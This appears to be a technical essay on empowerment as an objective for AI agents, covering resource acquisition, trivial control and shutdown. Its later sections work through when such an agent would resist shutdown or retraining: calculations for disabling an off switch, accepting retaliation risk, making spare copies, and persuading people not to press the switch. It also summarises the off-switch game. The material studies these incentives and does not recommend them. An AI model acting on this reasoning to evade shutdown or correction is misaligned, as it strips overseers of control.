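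This depends on the measure's unit of time. Ji and colleagues count the horizon in basic steps, however many steps a single skill takes. They show that if each of $K$ skills leads in one step to its own final state, empowerment is $\gamma \log_2 K$, because the observation sometimes comes before the skill has had any effect. By the same reasoning, if the results take $d$ steps to appear and nothing before then reveals which skill the agent chose, empowerment is $\gamma^d \log_2 K$. Under these conditions, a workshop that can make any of 1,000 products in ten steps gives an agent 3.5 bits of empowerment at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 9.0 bits at $\gamma = 0.99$. So in this version, broad skills do not make an agent far-sighted unless $\gamma$ is also high.

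Money shows how skills and horizon work together. Suppose an agent has 100 skills, 60 of which are purchases at the same price. It looks three actions ahead, and each different series of results leads to a different state that the agent can recognise. Without money, all 60 purchases are refused in the same way, so each action has 41 possible results instead of 100.

| Purchases the agent can afford | Possible outcomes | Empowerment | Gain |
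|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68,921 | 16.07 bits | |
| 1 | 359,260 | 18.45 bits | 2.38 bits |
| 2 | 787,600 | 19.59 bits | 1.13 bits |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 19.93 bits | 0.34 bits |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 19.93 bits | 0 bits |

Money for a fourth purchase is worth nothing because the agent looks only three actions ahead. If it looked a hundred actions ahead, it could use enough money for a hundred purchases. A longer horizon here increases the amount of money worth having, whereas in the maze it made all positions equal. The results differ because this agent cannot earn money. If it could earn money as quickly as it needed it, saving would matter much less, as with the key that the agent can fetch at any time.

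"Hire" and "persuade" also put someone else's actions at the agent's disposal. If an agent with 100 possible projects hires an assistant who can do any one of ten tasks at the same time, it has 1,000 possible combinations, which adds 3.32 bits to its empowerment.

### What the logarithm implies

Each extra bit of empowerment requires doubling the number of outcomes the agent can reach, so each additional outcome adds less than the one before. But it still adds something, so empowerment keeps rising however many outcomes the agent can already reach.

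How quickly the gains shrink depends on whether a resource adds outcomes or multiplies them. A new room adds its cells to those the agent could already reach. The assistant multiplies the outcomes by ten, and so does each additional one, provided that the agent can direct each separately and tell the results apart. Each assistant is therefore worth 3.32 bits, and the value of a workforce grows in proportion to its size. A panel of lamps with separate switches also multiplies outcomes, and costs much less. The logarithm is a reason for an agent to slow down only if doubling its outcomes gets harder as it grows.

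It also limits the risks that the agent will run. Suppose an agent has $E$ bits and sees a chance to gain one more for good, with a probability $p$ of losing everything for good. An agent that compares expected empowerment accepts if

$$(1-p)(E+1) > E, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p < \frac{1}{E+1}$$

Gaining one bit of empowerment doubles the number of outcomes an agent can reach. To gain that bit, an empowerment-maximising agent with 10 bits would accept a risk of at most 1/11, or 9.1%, of losing all its empowerment. With 20 bits, the limit is 1/21, or 4.8%. An agent that maximised the number of outcomes itself would accept any risk below 50% to double it. Larger gains justify larger risks. An empowerment-maximising agent with $E$ bits would accept a risk of up to $k/(E+k)$ to gain $k$ more, so with 20 bits it would accept a risk of up to one in three for ten more, which would multiply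 its outcomes by about a thousand.

An agent that is cautious about each gamble can still run a large risk overall. Suppose it starts with 20 bits and repeatedly takes gambles that would each add one bit, at the highest risk it will accept. It survives the first with probability 20/21, the second with probability 21/22, and so on. Multiplying these probabilities gives it a 20/40, or one-half, chance of reaching 40 bits.

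By the same arithmetic, an agent with 20 bits of empowerment would give up one bit, halving its possible outcomes, to remove any risk above 5% of permanent loss. An agent that already has a lot may therefore spend more effort protecting its position than adding to it.

### When agents share a world

Other agents can raise or lower an agent's empowerment. Capdepuy (2010) works through some small cases in the doctoral thesis *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*. In the first, two agents stand outside a bathroom with room for one. Each can stay where it is or move. While the bathroom is empty, both agents have one bit of empowerment. If agent A goes in, it still has one bit, since it can stay or leave, but agent B now has none, because it ends up waiting outside whatever it does.

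The pair does best if both stay outside, but A does best for itself by going in. A has one bit of empowerment in either place, but outside it would lose that bit if B went in first. A therefore takes the bathroom only to keep the options it already has, and B loses all of its control.

The second case replaces the bathroom with a well, which an agent can climb into but cannot leave unless the other agent helps. Neither agent has any reason to go in, and both do best when the well is empty. But if B is already at the bottom, A has no reason to rescue it, because A has one bit of empowerment either way. With B inside, that bit comes from A's choice between helping and not helping.

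Capdepuy then let two agents act at the same time. In a competitive version, the world alternates between a state where A's action largely determines what happens next and one where B's does. Capdepuy found one Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither agent could raise its own empowerment by changing its policy alone. In it, each agent kept trying to move the world to its preferred state and had about 0.06 bits of empowerment, although other pairs of policies would have given both about 0.15. In a version where both agents preferred the same state, the best equilibrium gave each agent 0.50 bits, the maximum possible. There were three other equilibria, and the worst gave each agent only 0.16 bits.

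In a third version, two agents climb a mountain with five levels above the ground. The top gives the most control, because an agent there can descend to any level in one action. An attempt to move up succeeds only 10% of the time alone, but 70% with help from an agent just above. When Capdepuy improved each agent's policy in turn for its own empowerment, the search kept cycling through solutions such as 0.66 and 1.10 bits per agent. Maximising the sum of their empowerment usually led to 1.55 bits each. Capdepuy suggests that the selfish agents may have done badly because a one-step measure is too short to capture the need for help, though the search method may also be to blame. If the first explanation is right, a longer horizon would make these agents more cooperative, because an agent that will need a partner later has a reason to keep that partner capable.

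Conflict is common because the agents' actions must pass through a shared environment before anyone can perceive their effects. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv call this environment a choke point in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*. In general, only one of two agents can exert its full control, and this restricts the other, unless they act on separate parts of the world. Coordination can raise what the pair achieves together, though it never more than doubled it in a sample of about 1.5 million simple two-agent worlds. But when the agents coordinate by following a common signal, the total information they send beyond what the signal already contains does not increase, so coordination helps a team more than it helps two agents maximising separately.

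Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, extend the calculation to continuous movement and treat other agents' actions as signal interference. In their first experiment, an elastic tendon joins the tips of two motorised pendulums. Each agent controls the torque at its own hinge, and only its own angle counts towards its empowerment. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to swing upright and stay there, holding the weaker one back through the tendon. When the motors were similar in strength, both pendulums could get upright together, but each then generally had less empowerment than a pendulum that dominated a much weaker partner.

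The weaker pendulum's angle was not part of the stronger one's objective, so the domination was a by-product. Shah and colleagues fixed the motor strengths, so neither agent could acquire more. Still, the results suggest why an agent with this objective would want extra strength if it could get it. They also tried an altruistic version, in which the right-hand agent maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment. The left pendulum then got upright over a much wider range of motor strengths, including some that had been too weak when both agents were selfish.

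The second experiment used a flock of 125 agents that tend to turn the same way as their neighbours. Under this rule alone, the flock soon lined up, and its members lost much of their control over their own headings. When each agent also steered to maximise its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. The agents protected their control by resisting their neighbours' influence. Shah and colleagues then had 99 agents in a flock of 100 maximise the empowerment of the remaining agent, the leader. The followers lined up with one another while the leader moved against them, and the leader's empowerment rose.

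The experiments show that a stronger agent can come to dominate weaker ones under this objective, but they don't show that far-sighted agents will try to become strong. No agent in either experiment made a long-term plan to gain influence. The pendulum agents looked 1.3 seconds ahead, and each agent chose its action as if the others were doing nothing.

### When more resources do not help

Some possessions do not let an agent bring about any new outcomes. Salge and colleagues show that a box the agent can push raises empowerment nearby only if the agent can perceive it. Otherwise, every cell has the same empowerment. A fixed box lowers empowerment around it by blocking the agent's movement, whether or not the agent perceives it. By the same logic, a second corkscrew adds little empowerment unless the first might break, and land that the agent can neither use nor sell adds none.

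Upkeep can cancel out the benefit of a resource. An agent with 100 possible results per action has 6.64 bits of empowerment, and an asset that doubles the results to 200 raises this to 7.64 bits. If looking after the asset takes up a fraction $f$ of the agent's actions, it is worth having only if $(1-f) \times 7.64 > 6.64$, so $f$ must be below about 13%. The more options an agent already has, the less upkeep each further doubling justifies. However, empowerment measures the best use an agent could make of its situation, so an asset never lowers empowerment if the agent can neglect it or throw it away without penalty. Upkeep does harm only when the agent cannot get out of it, as with a debt or an animal that becomes dangerous when hungry.

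The agent's need for energy, by contrast, gives it a reason to acquire resources. Belikov notes that an agent that seeks control over its next state may stay in a small area with many states within reach. He proposes testing such agents in environments with limited energy, where they could not stay there indefinitely. An agent that uses up its energy has to collect more, even if it already has all the options it can use. It needs enough to keep running, and a reserve if supplies are uncertain, but this need does not give it a reason to gather without limit.

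Resources can also attract rivals who make the results of an agent's actions unpredictable. Capdepuy calculates that the capacity of a one-bit channel falls to about 0.19 bits if a quarter of the results are reversed, and to zero if half are, because the results are then random. A fortune that doubles an agent's possible outcomes may therefore lower its empowerment if it attracts enough interference, so an agent that took this into account would sometimes do better to own less.

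The agent might also do better to learn about its rival or control it. One of Capdepuy's examples works like a stair light with a switch at each end. Someone who sets one switch without knowing the position of the other has no control over the light, so their empowerment is zero bits. Knowing the other switch's position, or fixing it in place, would restore the full bit. This kind of interference makes wealth less valuable to the agent and makes information about its rivals, and power over them, more valuable.

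## How the choice of outcomes that count can replace acquisition with trivial control

Whether a possession such as a corkscrew raises an agent's empowerment depends on what the agent perceives, so the choice of observations determines which possessions are worth having. Under some choices, an agent can achieve high empowerment by controlling something much easier to get than wealth or influence.

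### The box that only some agents perceive

In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues put a box in the middle of an open grid and calculated five-step empowerment in four versions. The agent either could or could not push the box, and either could or could not perceive where it was. With two steps, the outcomes are few enough to count by hand. Suppose the agent is standing directly west of the box:

| | Agent perceives the box | Agent does not perceive it |
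|---|---|---|
| Box moves when pushed | 16 outcomes, 4.00 bits | 13 outcomes, 3.70 bits |
| Box is fixed | 11 outcomes, 3.46 bits | 11 outcomes, 3.46 bits |

Far from the box, the agent always has 13 outcomes. The three extra outcomes in the first cell of the table come from places the agent can reach with or without moving the box. For example, going east and then north ends in the same position as going north and then east, but only the first route pushes the box. An agent that senses only its own position cannot tell the two results apart, so it has no reason to go near the box.

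Salge and colleagues point out that the agent's actions lead to the same number of world states in both cases, and only its ability to distinguish them differs. They suggest that designers could use this to steer an agent. For instance, calculating empowerment from a location sensor alone should make the agent concentrate on moving around. By the same logic, an agent has no reason to earn money if it observes neither its bank balance nor anything that money can change.

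### A notebook with a hundred cells

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe empowerment as an organism's potential to imprint information on its environment in a way that its own sensors can recapture. Writing in a notebook does exactly that. Suppose a notebook has $k$ cells. At each step the agent writes a 0 or a 1 in the next cell, overwriting whatever was there and returning to the first cell after the last. At the end it sees the whole notebook. In $n$ steps it can produce $2^n$ different results, up to a maximum of $2^k$, so

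$$\mathcal{E}_n = \min(n, k) \text{ bits}$$

The table compares this with walking on an endless open grid.

| Steps ($n$) | 20-cell notebook | 100-cell notebook | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 bits | 5 bits | 5.93 bits |
| 20 | 20 bits | 20 bits | 9.72 bits |
| 100 | 20 bits | 100 bits | 14.30 bits |
| 1,000 | 20 bits | 100 bits | 20.93 bits |

Walking gives slightly more empowerment over five steps, and it overtakes the small notebook before the horizon reaches a thousand steps. Matching the large notebook would take a horizon of about 800 trillion steps, because each new cell doubles the number of possible results, while each further step of walking only adds a ring of places around those already within reach.

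What the agent writes makes no difference to its potential empowerment, so a pure maximiser of potential empowerment would sit next to the notebook without writing anything. Belikov considers agents rewarded for the control they actually exert, and expects that such an agent might fill its notebook with random symbols, since choosing all symbols equally often gives the highest score. Similarly, an agent that can change the pixels of an image might produce something that looks like noise.

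Even influence over others can be trivial in this way. In another of Belikov's examples, two agents take turns sending messages. If the second agent has a fixed, distinct answer to each message, the first can choose which answer it will receive. With a vocabulary of 1,000 messages, the first agent has almost 10 bits of empowerment even if the second only repeats each message back.

The toy does have to respond to the agent. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) proves that any part of the world whose future is independent of the agent's skills drops out of the empowerment objective. A television showing static, which can captivate an agent that seeks surprises, is therefore worthless to an empowerment maximiser, while a screen that the agent can draw on is worth a lot.

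### Unlimited bits in a tiny space

A notebook has a fixed number of cells, but a joint angle can take infinitely many values. Ji and colleagues prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that this can make empowerment infinite while the agent's choices hardly matter. For any number of skills $K$ and any distance $\varepsilon$, they construct a continuous world in which each skill leads in one step to its own final state, and all of these states lie within $\varepsilon$ of a single point. Empowerment is $\gamma \log_2 K$, as it would be if the states were far apart. But if the reward changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, the expected rewards of any two skills differ by at most

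$$2\gamma\varepsilon$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and a robot has a million skills, each of which puts its fingertip at a different point within a millimetre of the same spot. The robot has 19.7 bits of empowerment. If its reward changes by at most one unit per metre, the rewards for the best and worst skills differ by at most 0.002 units. Adding skills that reach new points in the same space raises empowerment without limit, but the rewards still differ by at most 0.002 units.

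The result depends on perfect sensing, as Belikov's version of the problem shows. If the agent's reading is its action plus random noise, each halving of the noise adds about one bit to empowerment, which goes to infinity as the noise disappears. An agent can also raise its empowerment by making larger movements, so Belikov recommends limiting their range.

Ji and colleagues also show that, even in a finite world, an agent can have any amount of empowerment over some variables while its reward depends entirely on others that its skills do not affect. For example, someone who can set a lamp to any of a million colours has about 20 bits of empowerment but may be unable to stop a flood.

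### Adding noise and counting fewer variables

Ji and colleagues used two remedies in *Scaling Empowered Agents*. Their method estimates empowerment with a classifier, a neural network that predicts which skill the agent used from the states before and after. The estimate is higher when the skills are easier to identify. One remedy, used in worlds with continuous movement, was to add random noise to the states that the classifier received, so that skills had to differ by more than the noise to count as different. Salge and colleagues had noticed a related benefit in grid worlds, where a little noise favours action sequences that end far apart because their results overlap less.

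The other remedy is to count fewer variables. Ji and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in an arena with a ball. When they counted all 42 variables, including the robot's joint angles, the robot learned to walk to the middle of the arena. When they counted only the ball's position, it went to the ball.

A variant of the method that followed the definition of empowerment more closely did worse with all 42 variables. The classifier and the skills relied on small perturbations, so the empowerment estimate was high but the robot did little of interest. A more flexible classifier also gave higher estimates while the robot explored less. Noise was present in both cases, so it did not reliably prevent trivial control.

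Noise helps even less with a notebook, because a legible 0 and a legible 1 differ by far more than any reasonable amount of noise. Leaving the notebook out of the list of variables works only if the designers know in advance what is trivial, and it gives up much of the generality that made empowerment attractive. The list also shapes what the agent will pursue, as when Ji and colleagues counted only the agent's inventory in the survival game Crafter.

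### Camping on a toy

An agent might fixate on a switch with a great many settings, because the switch is easy to operate and gives immediate, predictable feedback. Belikov calls this "camping on a toy" and compares it to people getting hooked on computer games. Belikov thinks all rewards based on information have this problem, and that changing the agent probably won't solve it. Even people addicted to games eventually stop to eat, so the solution may have to come from the environment.

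Belikov therefore proposes giving the agent a limited store of energy, $e$, which every action uses up. As the store runs down, the agent loses control of its own movements:

$$a_{\text{effective}} = m(e)\,a + \sigma(e)\,\epsilon$$

Here $a$ is the movement the agent intends, $m(e)$ shrinks that movement when energy is low, and $\sigma(e)$ scales a random disturbance $\epsilon$ and grows as energy falls. An agent low on energy cannot set its switch reliably, so its empowerment drops even if it has not moved. Food restores energy but gives no reward of its own. Belikov expects the agent to alternate between looking for food and playing.

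Other agents might also draw the agent away from its toy. They can interfere with it, compete for the toy, or change the surroundings so much that staying put is no longer worthwhile. This won't work if the others are predictable or submissive, or if each agent keeps to its own toy and leaves the rest alone. Belikov proposes testing all this in a world of predators and prey, recording how long the predators spend on toys and how low their energy gets before they hunt.

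### Whether a toy leads back to resources

Defenders of the acquisition argument can reply that an agent with a toy and a long horizon still needs energy to use the toy and some means of protecting it, and that a bigger toy is itself a resource. This reply assumes an ideal maximiser, which would leave the toy if the eventual gain were large enough. *Scaling Empowered Agents* and Belikov's proposal concern learning agents, which may get stuck on a toy simply because every way of leaving it lowers their score at first.

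For such an agent, a toy makes other possessions less valuable only if the agent has to choose between them, for instance because the toy is chained to a desk or because using it takes up the whole horizon. Suppose instead that the agent carries a 20-cell notebook and can also bring about any of 100 outcomes elsewhere. If it has time to do both and perceives both results, it has 20 + 6.64 = 26.64 bits of empowerment. Enough money to raise the 100 outcomes to 1,000 would add 3.32 bits, the same as it would without the notebook.

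Protection is worth a great deal to a patient agent. If a toy gives $B$ bits at every step, and the agent has a probability $h$ of losing it for good at each step, the expected discounted total is

$$\frac{B}{1-\gamma(1-h)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.999$ and a one-in-a-thousand risk per step, this comes to about $500B$, compared with $1{,}000B$ without the risk. The agent would therefore give up the toy for almost 700 steps to build a wall that removed the risk, provided that the toy was safe in the meantime. At $\gamma = 0.9$, it wouldn't give up even one step. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) similarly links empowerment to survival, since an agent with more empowerment should on average have more ways to avoid dying.

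But an agent that needs protection needs only enough resources to remove the risk. Once the wall does that, a second wall adds nothing. The agent keeps building only if threats keep appearing or if rivals find a way over each new wall.

An agent that controls a small toy may also need little energy, and scarce energy may even make toys more attractive. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of an agent's body and environment together, for a given horizon, sensor resolution and energy cost, and proposes measuring it per joule. Marking a page in a notebook takes much less energy than rearranging a house, so an agent that had to save energy would often do better with the notebook.

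The strongest part of the reply is that the agent could want a bigger notebook. Each new cell adds a full bit of empowerment, no matter how many cells there already are, as long as the agent has time to write in it and can read it afterwards. An agent with a million-step horizon would want a million cells, and one with a longer horizon would want more.

Writing to a disk doesn't necessarily require much wealth. A one-terabyte disk holds 8 trillion bits, and an agent that writes a thousand bits per second would need about 250 years to fill it. An agent that writes 100 megabytes per second would fill it in less than three hours and then have a use for more disks. If that agent could also acquire faster equipment and perceive everything it had written, it would have a reason to gather money, energy and hardware on a large scale.

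Fixed sensors limit how much empowerment an agent can gain by acquiring resources. Suppose its only observation is a 640-by-480-pixel camera image with 24 bits of colour per pixel. Its empowerment cannot exceed about 7.4 million bits, whatever it owns. It reaches that limit if it puts a screen in front of the camera and can display any picture within its horizon. A factory or an army couldn't then raise its empowerment further. The agent would still want electricity to run the screen and a locked door to protect it, but it would have no use for wealth beyond what those required.

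The agent could buy a second camera and a second screen, which would double its empowerment if the objective counted both pictures, but would add nothing if the designers had defined empowerment over the first camera alone.

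## Why an off switch lowers empowerment and when an agent would disable it

Shutdown takes away every kind of control an agent has, trivial or not, so even an agent with no use for more wealth would lose all its empowerment if someone switched it off. The argument about off switches therefore applies to more agents than the argument about wealth. How much a switch lowers an agent's empowerment depends on how likely people are to use it, how far ahead the agent looks, and what happens to agents that interfere with it.

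### Death as zero empowerment

Empowerment cannot fall below zero, and it is zero when an agent has no influence on anything it perceives. Salge and colleagues treat this state as equivalent to the agent's death, so an agent that maximises empowerment has a drive to avoid dying, even if its designer adds no separate penalty for death.

Guckelsberger and Salge conclude in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?* that a robot that maintains its empowerment would try to hinder anyone shutting it down. A robot that is off has zero empowerment because nothing it could do would restore its control. A robot that maintained only its battery charge would have no reason to resist, since it can be off with a full battery.

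Empowerment is zero after shutdown, as it is after any other total loss of control. A robot that is awake but paralysed scores zero, and so does one whose every action has a random result.

### What a 1% risk costs

Suppose an agent can reliably reach $N$ distinguishable outcomes within its empowerment horizon. With probability $p$, someone switches it off before the final observation, whatever it does, and the observation is blank. Engineers call this an erasure channel: the message either arrives intact or doesn't arrive at all. Its capacity is

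$$\mathcal{E} = (1-p)\log_2 N$$

so a 50% chance of shutdown halves the agent's empowerment. On the open grid, where $N = 2n^2+2n+1$, a 1% risk of shutdown at every step has these effects:

| Empowerment horizon ($n$) | Chance of shutdown within it | Empowerment without the switch | Cost of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.32 bits | 0.02 bits |
| 5 | 4.9% | 5.93 bits | 0.29 bits |
| 20 | 18.2% | 9.72 bits | 1.77 bits |
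| 100 | 63.4% | 14.30 bits | 9.07 bits |

The switch lowers empowerment more at longer horizons because people have more time to press it and the agent has more outcomes to lose. With the switch in place, empowerment peaks at about 8 bits near $n = 27$ and then falls, since the agent will probably be switched off before it can reach the more distant cells.

Instead of disabling the switch, an agent might take a tool that doubles the number of outcomes it can reach. The tool is worth one bit if the agent is still on at the end, so it adds $1-p$ bits. At a horizon of $n = 11$ steps, the tool adds 0.90 bits and disabling the switch adds 0.84. At $n = 12$, the tool adds 0.89 and disabling the switch adds 0.94. An agent that could do only one of them would take the tool at horizons of up to 11 steps and disable the switch at 12 or more.

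These figures compare the agent's empowerment at a single moment. An agent that adds up empowerment over time also counts the later steps it would lose to a permanent shutdown. With a five-step empowerment horizon and $\gamma = 0.99$, its expected total is 593 bits if it disables the switch and 331 if it takes the tool. Disabling gives the larger total whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.92, or above about 0.98 if the empowerment horizon is only one step.

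Unlike in the locked courtyard, a long planning horizon can make up for a short empowerment horizon here, because an agent that is switched off has zero empowerment even over the shortest horizon. An agent that plans far ahead and predicts the risk of shutdown can therefore have a strong reason to disable its switch, even if it cannot measure distant possibilities.

### Knowing about the switch and paying for tampering

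All these calculations assume that the agent knows about the switch, can disable it and suffers no penalty for doing so.

The agent may not know that it can be shut down, because the standard formula treats the agent as something outside the world that can always send out any sequence of actions. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* points out that somebody can unplug the wire that carries those actions. An agent whose model leaves this out would not expect shutdown to reduce its empowerment. Cannell expects capable agents to need a realistic model of themselves for other reasons, so they may eventually learn that they can be shut down.

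Designers could also penalize tampering with the switch. For the agent with a five-step empowerment horizon, disabling the switch raises the expected total by about 310 bits at $\gamma = 0.99$ and by about 5,400 at $\gamma = 0.999$, so a penalty that deters one agent may not deter a more patient one. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, Benavoli and colleagues prove that no ordinary utility scale can encode a rule that disobeying a shutdown command is never permissible. The penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward, so the designer has to give the command absolute priority instead. A finite penalty would be enough on the grid only because the largest possible gain is known there.

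### Distant and temporary shutdowns

A shutdown scheduled for 50 steps from now has no effect on an agent's 20-step empowerment. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) describes empowerment as local in this sense: it does not change behaviour over the very long term, and death has no effect on it.

The same blind spot appeared in a computer game companion that Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton built for *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*. The companion accompanies a player through a dungeon and maximises a weighted sum of its own empowerment, the player's empowerment, and its influence on what the player perceives. It normally looked two actions ahead, and at first it protected the player only if the player could die within that time, because losing one of ten health points made no difference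 to what the player could do next. In Quanta Magazine's 2017 interview *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, Salge recalled that the companion would occasionally shoot the player. The designers fixed this by making injured characters' actions less reliable, so that every injury immediately lowered empowerment. Salge added that a much longer lookahead could also have solved the problem.

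A distant shutdown matters more to an agent with a long planning horizon. If empowerment is otherwise constant, a permanent shutdown at step $T$ removes a fraction $\gamma^T$ of its discounted total. For a shutdown 50 steps away, that is about 0.5% at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 61% at $\gamma = 0.99$.

Temporary shutdowns are less serious. Guckelsberger and Salge note that turning off a conventional robot is usually a minor problem, because it does not need to repair itself constantly and somebody can turn it back on, though it will eventually decay beyond recovery if nobody does. On the open grid, an agent with a hundred-step horizon loses only 0.30 bits to a ten-step pause that starts at once, because it can still move for 90 steps. An agent with a five-step horizon loses all 5.93 bits. A paused agent therefore has zero empowerment only if the restart lies beyond its horizon, which weakens the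 argument's fifth step for short pauses.

A patient agent might even switch itself off. Suppose an agent with 5.93 bits of empowerment could permanently gain one more bit from an upgrade that required a ten-step pause. Even if every step of the pause counted as zero bits, the upgrade would be worthwhile at any $\gamma$ above about 0.985. The agent would also avoid a pointless pause if doing so lost it little empowerment.

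### A switch that people use only after bad conduct

People rarely switch machines off at random, so suppose they do so only if the agent enters a forbidden cell. An agent that stays out of those cells is never switched off, but the switch still lowers its potential empowerment, which depends on everything the agent could do, including things it never will. All the forbidden cells lead to the same blank observation. If they make up a tenth of the cells within reach, the switch reduces potential empowerment by about $\log_2(1/0.9)$, or 0.15 bits, however far ahead the agent looks. A switch that people press at random reduces it by 9.07 bits at a horizon of a hundred steps.

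People might also shut an agent down for tampering with its off switch. An agent with a five-step horizon can keep 5.78 bits of empowerment by obeying, or try for 5.93 by disabling the switch. Trying is worthwhile only if the chance that it leads to shutdown is below 2.6%. With a hundred-step horizon, the limit falls to 1.1%, because the agent has more to lose but still gains only 0.15 bits. A longer horizon therefore makes obedience more attractive if obedience reliably keeps the agent switched on.

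An agent would disable an off switch only if it believed that the switch lowered its empowerment. In the dungeon game, the companion at first assumed that the player acted at random and might shoot it at any moment, so it kept out of the player's line of fire. Salge described it as "very afraid of you". Guckelsberger and colleagues then added a trust function, which removed from the companion's predictions any player action likely to reduce its empowerment to zero. The companion became more willing to stay within the player's range.

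The designers removed the danger from the companion's calculations without the companion learning that this player was trustworthy. It would have made the same prediction about a player who meant to kill it. Applying the same correction to an off switch would remove the agent's incentive to disable it by making the agent wrong about what people might do. If the agent later learned a more accurate model of people, it would regain the incentive.

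### Retaliation and spare copies

Suppose people press the switch at random, and trying to disable it leads to immediate shutdown with probability $r$ and otherwise succeeds. The agent then compares $(1-r)\log_2 N$ for trying with $(1-p)\log_2 N$ for leaving the switch alone, where $p$ is the probability that people press it within the horizon. It tries whenever $r$ is less than $p$. If people press the switch with 1% probability at each step, the agent would accept up to about a 4.9% chance of immediate shutdown at a five-step horizon and a 63% chance at a hundred steps.

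*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes a feedback loop that makes this worse. People who suspect that an agent has reasons to seize control may shut it down first, and an agent that expects this has more reason to avoid shutdown. In the model, if suspicion raises the risk of shutdown from 1% to 5% per step, an agent with a five-step horizon would accept a 22.6% chance of immediate shutdown to get rid of the switch, up from 4.9%. The paper also suggests that an agent could gradually reduce its exposure by moving industrial capacity off Earth, which would change its incentives without a direct confrontation.

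A spare copy is another kind of protection, but its value depends on what counts as the agent. Cannell notes that a program must identify the agent in each predicted future to calculate its empowerment. If the objective is tied to one body, a copy elsewhere does nothing to offset that body's shutdown. If the objective also counts a copy that would continue where the original stopped, empowerment falls to zero only if people shut down both. If each has a separate 1% risk of shutdown per step, the switches lower empowerment at a hundred steps by 5.75 bits instead of 9.07. The agent then has less reason to tamper with either switch and more reason to make copies, which need hardware to run on.

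### Avoiding shutdown, disabling the switch and resisting new goals

An agent can avoid shutdown without disabling anything. In the survival game Crafter, for example, a player stays alive by eating and fending off monsters, and has no off switch to disable. A robot can stay away from the person who carries its remote control. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarises tests in which some language models went further and interfered with a shutdown mechanism.

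*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives its model robot separate actions for blocking its shutdown and for causing it. A safe agent should do neither and should work effectively while it is on. An agent could technically meet this requirement by leaving the off switch intact and persuading people not to use it. *The Law of Stop* warns that patience can strengthen an agent's incentive to manipulate the button, and notes that a learning agent may respond to repeated interruptions by avoiding them or by seeking them.

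An empowerment maximiser might prefer taking the switch to breaking it. Salge and Polani give the example of an agent that likes to stand where it could jump off a cliff, without intending to jump. Controlling the switch would similarly give the agent one more possible outcome, being switched off. At a five-step horizon, it would have 62 outcomes instead of the 61 it would have after destroying the switch, a gain of about 0.02 bits.

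An agent can avoid shutdown or disable the switch without amassing resources. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that Turner and colleagues give little argument for their suggestion that agents that avoid shutdown will also accumulate resources. Disabling the switch, like building the wall that protects a toy, brings no further benefit once the risk is gone.

Changing an agent's goals does not by itself change its potential empowerment, because the measure does not depend on what the agent will actually do. If engineers retrained an empowerment-driven robot to sort post but left its body, sensors, tools and permissions alone, its potential empowerment in any given place would stay the same. Its effective empowerment might fall if it lost some of its learned skills, but the objective in the argument rewards potential empowerment.

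A robot that plans ahead may still have an indirect reason to resist retraining. If it expects that retraining would lead it to spend its time in a sorting room, with 6 bits of empowerment, instead of a workshop, with 10, it would lose 4 bits at every later step, compared with 10 under permanent shutdown. If its new goal would also keep it in the workshop, it would lose nothing. The robot also has this reason only if it predicts how retraining will change its behaviour.

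*Institutional AI* (2026) lists both self-preservation and preserving one's current goals among the subgoals that capable systems might develop. An empowerment maximiser could resist permanent shutdown but accept retraining that changed its goals, as long as the retraining left it with as many options.

### Why uncertainty about human wishes can make a robot defer

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that has a reason to leave its switch alone. The robot can act at once, bypassing human oversight. It can switch itself off. Or it can propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to press the switch. It wants whatever is best for the human, but it does not know how much the action is worth to them. Call that value $U$, and count shutdown as zero. If the human always makes the right choice, the average values are

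$$\text{act: } \mathbb{E}[U] \qquad \text{switch off: } 0 \qquad \text{wait: } \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$$

Suppose $U$ is equally likely to be $+10$ or $-6$. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, but waiting is worth 5, because the human stops the action when it would do harm. If the robot is switched off, it can infer that the action was bad by its own standards.

Waiting is less valuable if the human makes mistakes. In the same example, if the human makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting is worth $5-8e$, so the robot should wait only if $e$ is below 37.5%. A robot that is certain of $U$ has nothing to learn from the human, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is then optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. As an example, they say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

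Later papers generalise the result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. It does not prove that uncertainty is always enough.

For a pure empowerment maximiser, by contrast, acting at once is worth $\log_2 N$ bits, switching off is worth zero, and waiting is worth $(1-p)\log_2 N$. None of these values includes a term for what the human wants. If the human presses the switch, the agent learns that the human disliked the action, but not that the action was bad by the agent's own standards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also find that if the human's choice is random and unrelated to $U$, waiting is never better than the best alternative.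 An empowerment maximiser is in much the same position even if the human has good reasons for pressing the switch.

The robot could still learn something useful from a person reaching for the switch, for example, that the bridge it is about to cross will collapse. But a warning would help it more than a shutdown. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that even a robot that cares about human wishes might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know elsewhere, and only then decide.

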